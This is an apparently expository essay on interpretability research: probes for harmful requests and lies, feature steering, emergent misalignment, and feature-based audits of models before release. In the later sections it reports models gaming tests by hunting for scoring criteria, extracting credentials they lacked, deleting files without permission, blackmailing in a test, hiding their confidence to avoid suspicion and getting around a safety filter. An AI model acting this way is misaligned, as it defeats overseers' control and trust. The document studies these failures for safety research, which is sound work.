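### Two ways to predict a mistake

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model has computed the causal variable for a new prompt. The researcher moves the relevant part of the new prompt's activation into k familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and checks the answers:

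score = (1/k) × (number of familiar prompts on which the model now gives the algorithm's answer)

Suppose the new prompt has two Chinese names, Li Bai and Du Fu, and Du Fu is giving the book. The correct answer is Li Bai, so the position is "first". One of the familiar prompts has Anna and Tom, with Anna giving, and the model normally answers "Tom". After the swap, the algorithm's answer is "Anna", the first name. If the model gives the algorithm's answer on 19 of 20 familiar prompts, the score is 0.95, and the researcher predicts that the model will also answer the new prompt correctly. If the Chinese names kept the model from detecting which one was repeated, the swapped activation would carry no clear position. The score might be close to 0.5, and the researcher would expect a mistake.

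Averaging over many familiar prompts matters because the rest of the activation also influences the answer. A variable that controls the answer across all these prompts is more likely to control it on a new one.

Value probing is cheaper because it needs no swaps once DAS has found the subspace. The researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, here "first" or "second", from the subspace. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the more likely value:

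score = max(p_first, p_second)

A probability of 0.98 suggests the model has computed a clear position, and 0.55 suggests it has not. Once DAS has found the variable, neither method needs examples of the model's mistakes. An ordinary correctness probe does need them, because it learns to separate activations that precede right answers from those that precede wrong ones.

### Ten altered prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, each with its own causal variables:

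- Names: the position of the unrepeated name.
- Price range: whether an item's price is above a lower bound, and whether it is below an upper bound.
- Cities: the country of a given city.
- Multiple choice: the position of the right option in a question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
- Harry Potter: whether to refuse. The model's instructions tell it to pretend not to know the books, and a user asks which book a passage comes from.

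They trained or tuned every method on ordinary prompts, then altered the prompts in two ways per task, choosing changes that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. With Chinese names, for example, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and each method's score is its AUC for telling them apart.

The table shows seven of the ten alterations. For output confidence and counterfactual simulation, it gives the best-scoring version of each method.

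| Alteration | Output confidence | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Price: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities: template in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
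| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first on eight of the ten alterations. The most striking result was for Chinese names. The probe at the last token had scored 0.822 on ordinary names but lost accuracy on Chinese ones, so much of what it had learned about mistakes applied only to the ordinary prompts. The position variable still separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The model therefore seems to have used the same method whenever it answered correctly, and the probe's loss of accuracy was mostly due to the probe itself.

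Other methods did as well or better in several cases. On unaltered prompts, the last-token probe beat counterfactual simulation on the price task (0.955 against 0.907) and the Harry Potter task (0.940 against 0.919), while confidence was slightly better than counterfactual simulation on multiple choice (0.810 against 0.785). Confidence also did clearly better on longer Harry Potter passages. In the city task, confidence scored 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932 with examples from Vietnam, which barely affected the model's accuracy. Examples from Suriname made the model much less accurate, and confidence dropped to 0.739 at best while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Value probing was often mediocre.

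Counterfactual simulation differs from the last-token probe in both location and method. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on the causal variables and on the rest of the activation, so the locations can be compared using the same method. Averaged over all ten alterations, the probe scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 at the last token and 0.68 on the rest of the activation. For multiple choice and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token, so the causal-variable and last-token probes scored nearly the same. On the other six alterations, the causal-variable probe always scored higher than the last-token probe.

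Causal variables therefore have an advantage, but it is smaller than the headline results suggest, and it has exceptions. When Huang and colleagues reworded the name task as a story with a question, the probe on the causal variable scored 0.665, lower than the 0.749 scored by the probe on the rest of the activation.

### What the comparison leaves untested

Huang and colleagues compared variables that a model uses with features chosen without causal evidence. They did not compare role labels with subject-matter labels, and a variable that a model uses also has a subject matter. In the city task, the variable's subject matter is "the country of the city", and the swaps show that the model uses this variable to answer. To isolate the value of the causal evidence, a researcher could read the same country from a place in the model where changing it has no effect on the answer, and test whether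 that reading predicts mistakes equally well.

A variable that the model uses can still be a poor predictor of its behavior. Huang and colleagues found that higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better prediction, but the link disappeared as that accuracy approached 100%. Some early representations strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. An accurate description of such a representation's role could therefore be of little use for predicting failures.

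Counterfactual simulation may also have had more information to work with. To predict the answer after a swap, the researcher needs the variable's value for the new prompt, and Huang and colleagues allow this to come from either the prompt or the model's answer to it. Taking it from the prompt amounts to solving the name task for the model. A probe or a confidence score doesn't get this help, so if the high scores depend on taking the value from the prompt, part of the lead is unsurprising.

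The method works only if someone knows the algorithm and the model uses the same one throughout the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that when a data set mixes tasks with different mechanisms, standard methods can merge them into one circuit that looks about as faithful as separate ones. MMLU may well have this problem, since it covers subjects from international law to abstract algebra. Huang and colleagues could use only its multiple-choice format as the shared algorithm, and their method's lead on MMLU was small.

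Olympiad mathematics has no known algorithm. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still solve variants of it, for instance with different numbers. In preliminary trials on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe may have been barely better than chance.

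### Attention heads that predict a rule they suppress

Causal evidence can also lead to the wrong prediction. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly: accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or accept only those that are also properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings like "())(()", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, to find out which rule each model had learned.

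Researchers tried to predict whether models would apply the nesting rule to new strings, using only attention patterns on familiar strings. In some models, a head at the last position attended to earlier positions according to whether more parentheses had closed than opened by that point, which breaks proper nesting. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the rule to the new strings. "Tracks nesting violations" describes what the head responds to, and it predicted the models' behavior on a kind of input absent from their training.

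Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. The effect depended on the type of head:

| Type of head | How it attends | Effect of removal on use of the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | always more to violations | weaker |
| Sign-matching | to violations if the string ends on one, otherwise to the other positions | stronger |

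Sign-matching heads were much more common than the other type. Models that had them tended to follow the nesting rule more often than other models, even though the heads themselves suppressed it. Someone who knew only the heads' causal role would have predicted the opposite. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, the heads are evidence about what the model has learned, even though they don't help the model apply it.

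Testing the heads on familiar data would have been misleading in another way. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on that data by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher might have concluded that the patterns had no role. The effects of removal on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues think that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

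A few single-layer models classified familiar strings correctly but switched methods on the new ones, classifying them by their first symbol alone. That rule would have failed on the training data. A quarter of the sign-matching heads also switched to favoring violations on the new strings, so no label based on familiar strings would have been right for these heads on both sets.

In a second experiment, 79 small language models learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The training data were consistent with both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main verb's auxiliary. Attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted which rule a model would use on new sentences, but removing their attention pattern left the model's behavior essentially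 unchanged.

These findings are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two teams predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers would be wrong, so it helped to check whether the model had computed what the answer required. To predict which of many models had learned a certain rule, Li and colleagues could use any reliable sign, whether or not it was part of the mechanism. But they needed many models trained on the same task to establish that a sign was reliable, and developers of large models can't train hundreds of copies for this purpose.

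### Probes for harmful requests

Monitoring tools mostly rely on subject-matter labels such as "harmful request", with no causal evidence for them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes for harmful requests on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish a set of harmful questions from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out examples from the same sources, but the probes caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and in some cases almost none. Probes on the larger models did no better.

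Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned from AdvBench and other sets of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have classified the new requests as harmless. On Llama-3.1 8B, the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did so for only 20.6% of them. When GPT-4o also reworded these requests, the probe classified 96.0% as harmless. The probes also classified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful.

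This is strong evidence that the probe relied on surface cues, because its classification changed with the wording while the content stayed harmless. Weaker evidence comes from another test, in which a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Surface cues were therefore sufficient there, but the probes may not have relied on them.

Google DeepMind got almost the opposite result in the same year. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a probe for harmful intent on Gemma-2 9B and tested it on new data sets, including AdvBench, with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless tasks that used harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters. The probe's AUC was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data.

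The training data probably explain much of the difference. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their two original sets well because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probe. Their training examples also included jailbreaks and harmless tasks with harmful wording, so a probe that relied on wording would have made mistakes during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the harmful training sets consisted largely of questions and the new ones largely of instructions, so a probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would miss most of the new requests.

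The studies also used different measures. Wang and colleagues' low figures are for sets in which every request is harmful, so they depend on the threshold above which the probe counts a request as harmful. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe could rank new requests fairly well while still scoring almost all the harmful ones below its old threshold.

The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and combinations of about 20 features fitted it but did worse than an ordinary probe on new data. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected SAE features to hold up better than the probe, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental cues. They offer several explanations for the result: harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, the SAE may have missed relevant directions, or its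 features may represent the accidental cues just as well as the real ones. They had also used the SAE to find and remove the accidental cues, which helped the ordinary probe too.

Discussing these results on LessWrong, the researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition into meaningful features might not have beaten an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAE features are good. He thought it would be fairer to let people remove features they judge irrelevant. Another reader suggested that the model may have its own concept that overlaps with "harmful intent" without matching it exactly. A feature for that concept would do worse on the researchers' labels but might better predict whether the model will refuse, a possibility none of these experiments tested.

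*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos disrupt probes for malicious intent in Llama-3.1 8B, even though the probes had an AUC of 99.8% on clean text. A typo doesn't change what the user wants, so the label is still correct. Either the probes depend on incidental details of spelling, or the typo changes how the model represents the request.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares harmful requests with legitimate ones about the same material, such as a request from a security researcher reviewing harmful instructions. The probe can score a harmful request higher than its legitimate partner, but scores overlap across pairs, so a threshold low enough to catch the harmful requests would also block legitimate work. The label is too broad here because the probe detects risky material, which accompanies harmful requests in most test sets.

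Such a probe may still work after a model's behavior changes, since Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal largely survived fine-tuning that removed refusals. Probes are less certain to work in a new setting. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes would work in other deployed systems. It also excludes from training and testing any passages that the judge model left unlabelled, which may remove some of the hardest cases.

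### Probes for lies

Lies are harder to label than harmful requests because the label depends on what the model believes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a well-known deception probe from instructions to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. In such data, dishonesty is easy to confuse with other things that change with the instruction.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had the models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play the character, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting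 the instruction.

Three further tests reversed the usual link between truth and something that often accompanies it:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- The character's belief: the prompt describes someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
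- Compliance: the model must answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" as the sum of 7 and 6. The true answer breaks the instruction and the false one follows it.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and was the best at separating true from false answers in the role-play. The probes were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, which suggests that the surface cues came from the data and that the models did represent something closer to truth.

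The role-play results depend partly on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent answers as its default assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood can mislead a user regardless of why the model produced it. But a probe that follows the character's beliefs might correctly read what the model treats as true while playing the part. In that case, the model's state has changed with the role, and "lie" is the wrong label for what the probe detects.

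A probe can score perfectly on new topics by relying on a surface cue. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUC of 1.000 on each of the other two. But the examples for all three subjects used the same format, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) varied the type of lie as well. On Llama-3.3 70B, probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to those five types, and neither did probes trained on lies in settings where lying is expected. The probes from those settings had an AUC of about 0.28, so they tended to rank truths and lies the wrong way round. A probe that had learned to detect whether an answer violates expectations would behave like this. The sycophancy result may instead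 come from later training, which seems to have changed how the models represent sycophantic lies. The direction for these lies was more similar to the other truth directions in base models than in chat models.

A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them, which shows that a general direction for truth can exist even when narrowly trained probes miss it. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) takes the same approach on a larger scale, training lie probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and reports that they detect sabotage effectively. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which either "Yes" or "No" can be a lie, so the probe can't rely much on the wording of the reply and has to use information about what came before.

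Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a single probe is the best way to detect deception. Their universal probe improved on the standard one by only 0.032 AUC, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have gained 0.108. The larger gain depends on choosing the probes after seeing the results, though experiments with artificial data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. They conclude that organizations should decide which kinds of deception concern them and train a probe for each. The label "deception" may cover too many different behaviors for one direction to represent.

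### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Most of these probe studies test whether a label still fits new text. Researchers at Anthropic asked whether descriptions of a model's internals help predict what the model will do. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for edits to a prompt that change a model's behavior. A second model, the predictor, reads a transcript and a claim that an edit changes the behavior, and judges whether the claim is true. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the first model's activations, such as an SAE or a system that describes activations in ordinary language.

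None of the predictors given these tools did better than one that saw only the transcript. This may be because the transcript already contained most of the relevant information, or because the predictors made poor use of the tools. None of the tools supplied a tested causal variable like those of Huang and colleagues, so such variables might still help. Better predictions were possible, since models trained on CHIVE's examples improved substantially, even in settings left out of their training.

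## Which description is more useful for safety interventions?

To make a model safer by changing one of its components, researchers have to find the right one among thousands or millions, then predict what the change will do. Subject-matter labels help with the search because people can read and judge them. Predicting the effect requires evidence about the component's functional role. The best-known safety studies used both kinds of description, but in different orders.

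### Deleting a misleading cue

Marks's suggestion that people remove features they judge irrelevant came from his earlier work. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) and tested it on a classifier that had learned the wrong cue.

The classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. It works from the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels gave it no reason to prefer profession over gender. SHIFT has four steps:

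1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep those with a large effect. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The person sees the texts that activate the feature most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
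3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data with those features still off.

The effect in the first step is

effect of a feature = loss with the feature at zero − loss without intervention

where the loss is −log p for the correct label. An exact calculation would need a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from gradients at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero.

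They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. All figures in the table are percentages. The second column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
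| Concept bottleneck (a rival method) | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features with most effect on gender accuracy deleted | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns also show that the deletion made the classifier less accurate for male professors and female nurses. The original classifier was right about 99% of the time for these groups, but only about 24% of the time for female professors and male nurses. SHIFT lowered the first figure to about 92% and raised the second to about 84%. Further training brought them to 95% and 91%, respectively.

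Causal evidence narrowed the search to 67 features but couldn't show which to delete, because features for gender and profession both help the classifier get the right answer on the training data. To choose, someone has to know what the features are about and what the classifier is supposed to use. The fifth row of the table suggests that this judgment was good. For that row, Marks and colleagues selected features using the balanced data, which SHIFT never sees, and the result was no better on profession and worse on the worst group. But the person judging the features for SHIFT also saw what each one promoted, so this was not a test of trigger-based labels alone.

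SHIFT depends on components that people can interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried it with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and abandoned that version. The method also removes only the cues that a person recognises as misleading, and gender is an easy one to recognise. Smith and colleagues later also used SAE features to find misleading cues, but they corrected the training data instead of changing the model's features.

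### Finding the source of malicious answers

SHIFT starts from a known task, so a person can decide what is irrelevant to it. There is no such task to judge against in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

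A search for features about cars or code would not have explained this answer. The team, at OpenAI, instead compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They measured the average activation of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
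4. They labelled the ten features from the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.

Subtracting the chosen features from the misaligned models also made those models behave better. The features were selected without using their labels, and some labels would have been a poor guide because few safety teams would search for them. The feature with the strongest effect is labeled "toxic persona", which sounds relevant. But six of the other nine have labels connected with sarcasm, satire or snide criticism, and two more are labeled "miscellaneous fiction and narration" and "first-person narrative".

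### Is "toxic persona" a topic or a role?

In web text, the "toxic persona" feature is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. When the researchers amplified it, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain. The label therefore fits both the texts that activate the feature and the text it makes the model write, much as "desperate" does for the emotion vector.

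The word "persona" adds a claim about the feature's role. Wang and colleagues think that the model learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. These characters also do other bad things, so the model becomes malicious in general. There is some independent support from reasoning models, whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers.

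However, the feature's measured role is narrower than its label. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which the "sarcasm/satire" feature could cause. No single feature reproduced the full mix of misbehavior seen in any of the fine-tuned models. "Toxic persona" accurately describes the character the model imitates when someone amplifies the feature, but fine-tuning changes more than this one feature.

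Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models' rate of such answers back close to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the ones most responsible for these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which is further evidence for the subject-matter half of the label.

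Features chosen by examining misaligned models might reflect the misalignment without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. It also tests persona separately from style, because earlier studies of activations had found the two entangled. Intervening on a feature that carries both might change a model's tone when a safety team meant to change only its conduct.

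### Warnings during fine-tuning

Developers would prefer to notice a problem before training ends. To test whether the "toxic persona" feature could help, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the resulting models scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

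Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early-warning system. But they trained a separate model on each mixture, so the experiment doesn't show the feature rising before bad behavior within one training run. A developer who trained on the 5% mixture might have gotten an alarm about a harmless model.

A model trained to cheat on programming tests is a better example. It too scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its "toxic persona" feature was more active than in a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat. Further tests found problems, including a greater willingness to sabotage oversight and to state answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them. The feature was a useful warning sign of these confident answers, even though amplifying it in the original GPT-4o did not increase them.

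The selection method also needs a test for the misbehavior, which developers won't have for problems nobody has thought of. Wang and colleagues therefore tried ranking features by their change in activation on the fine-tuning examples alone. "Toxic persona" and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone could look through the 100 labels for anything alarming, but would need some behavior to measure in order to confirm a suspicion by steering.

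The best argument for subject-matter labels in safety work is that a person can read a hundred of them without knowing in advance what has gone wrong. But that person might not pick out "sarcasm in fiction" as the sign of a dangerous model, and Wang and colleagues already knew which features they hoped to find.

### Retraining and other simple remedies

The features were more useful for diagnosing emergent misalignment than for correcting it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, which required no features or labels. Training on correct health advice didn't require them either, and it reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% even though the advice was unrelated to code.

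Retraining also had limits. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so part of its original fault remained. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to normal after 180 training steps. Even so, a developer who can retrain a model has little reason to steer it at every token instead, especially if up to a tenth of the steered answers are incoherent.

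Prompting takes even less effort, and it did best on AxBench. But that benchmark doesn't test safety, and a prompt is little help against a user who is trying to get around it. Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also argues for simple methods in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda's example is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises tests, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. On this view, researchers should judge a technique by whether it helps with a concrete safety task, and a detailed account of the model's components has to help enough to justify the effort of producing it.

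### Choosing between features with the same label

When a team does need to intervene on a feature, searching by label often turns up several candidates. Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic described two such features in May 2026. Both activate on the word "green" and promote words related to green. When asked for the color of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing the first feature did not change this answer, while suppressing the second changed it to "Red".

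To tell the two apart, the researchers listed the later features each one influences most, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. The first feature mainly influences features for hexadecimal color codes, which specify colors on web pages. The second influences features for naming colors, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore tested the first feature by asking the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

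They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a certain prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
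|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given the standard evidence for labels, Opus did barely better than guessing here, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen features that looked alike. Information about later features helped, but Opus still often ranked the wrong feature first, and ten groups is a small sample.

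The same problem came up in an audit for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail someone when amplified. It was also the only one connected to features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. A team that monitored or suppressed the first "desperation" feature it found could easily have picked one with no effect on blackmail.

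### Labelled features in audits before release

Companies now use labelled features when they examine new models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanies the model, describes how the company monitored the model's training. Researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find a matching SAE feature for each. During training, they regularly sampled the model's work and flagged any sample in which the activity of one of these features was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

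Many of the flags were unimportant. A deception feature may be active because the model is reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. A version of Claude grouped the flagged samples so that researchers could discard such cases, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged one sample in which the model searched the computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score, and eventually found them. In another, a "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active while the model emptied files it had been asked to delete, because a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The company sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never used the features' activations directly as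 a training signal.

For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the features cause anything. People only need the labels to find samples worth reading, and the samples then provide the evidence. Probes and Latent Guard are also useful whether or not the features they rely on are causal, as long as they keep working on new data.

Features can also help establish whether misconduct was deliberate. In one episode, an early version of the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once it saw the answer, and features for avoiding suspicion were active when it widened its stated margin of error to look less certain than it was.

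### When amplifying "unsafe code" leads to a refusal

Anthropic also tested what some of these features do, and the results often contradicted the obvious reading of the label. In one session, a user asked the model to submit code with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the signing credentials. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

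Subtracting this feature made the model stop searching for credentials and try to do the job by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, this time because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and stronger amplification then triggered refusals.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude to it. In this account, a small amount of the feature makes the action more salient to the model, while a large amount triggers whatever makes the model refuse. Consistent with this, the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented unpleasant, intense emotions, but even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

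The label "unsafe and risky code" is accurate and was useful for finding the episode. But a developer who permanently removed the feature to prevent unsafe actions might also weaken the model's tendency to stop when it detects one. Before removing the feature, the developer would need to steer it in both directions, at several strengths and in several kinds of task.

The effects of personality and emotion directions were more consistent, though not always easy to predict. Anthropic builds its persona vectors by having models act out different personalities and comparing their activations. The researchers took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times.

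Adding the vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model more careful, as most people would expect from the labels. Peiris cites this result. But adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model think less before acting and do more damage. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the "calm" vector had eliminated blackmail in one scenario. A developer who concluded from this that calm is generally safe could make a coding agent more destructive. The pattern also appeared without steering. Before destructive actions, the positive emotion vectors were more active, and the vectors for rigor less active, than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think.

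Anthropic had less success explaining how training had produced the misconduct. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and a feature's effect had no clear relation to how much its activity had increased. OpenAI's search for persona features relied on such a relation. Wang and colleagues caution that the search may have worked because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes learned more by searching the training data for phrases typical of the misconduct.

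### Descriptions in whole sentences

Feature labels are short, and an SAE may have no feature for the concept an auditor needs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with a paragraph of text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the error

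‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. After training, the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the auditors to look for a cause in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

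The written descriptions can also correct a misleading feature label. In one Mythos Preview session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. The descriptions suggested that the model considered this workaround legitimate, even though features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active. Anthropic concluded that the features registered the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The distinction matters for the assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic reports that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive.

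The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text, although the general theme is usually right. Interventions based on them are also unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, then steered with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

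In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models into components and describing how those components interact. The team now prioritizes monitoring misconduct that models don't mention in their written reasoning, and finding its causes. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. An auditor can begin to answer the first question with labels or written descriptions, but the second is about causes and usually requires an experiment.

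### Does it matter that a model recognises a test?

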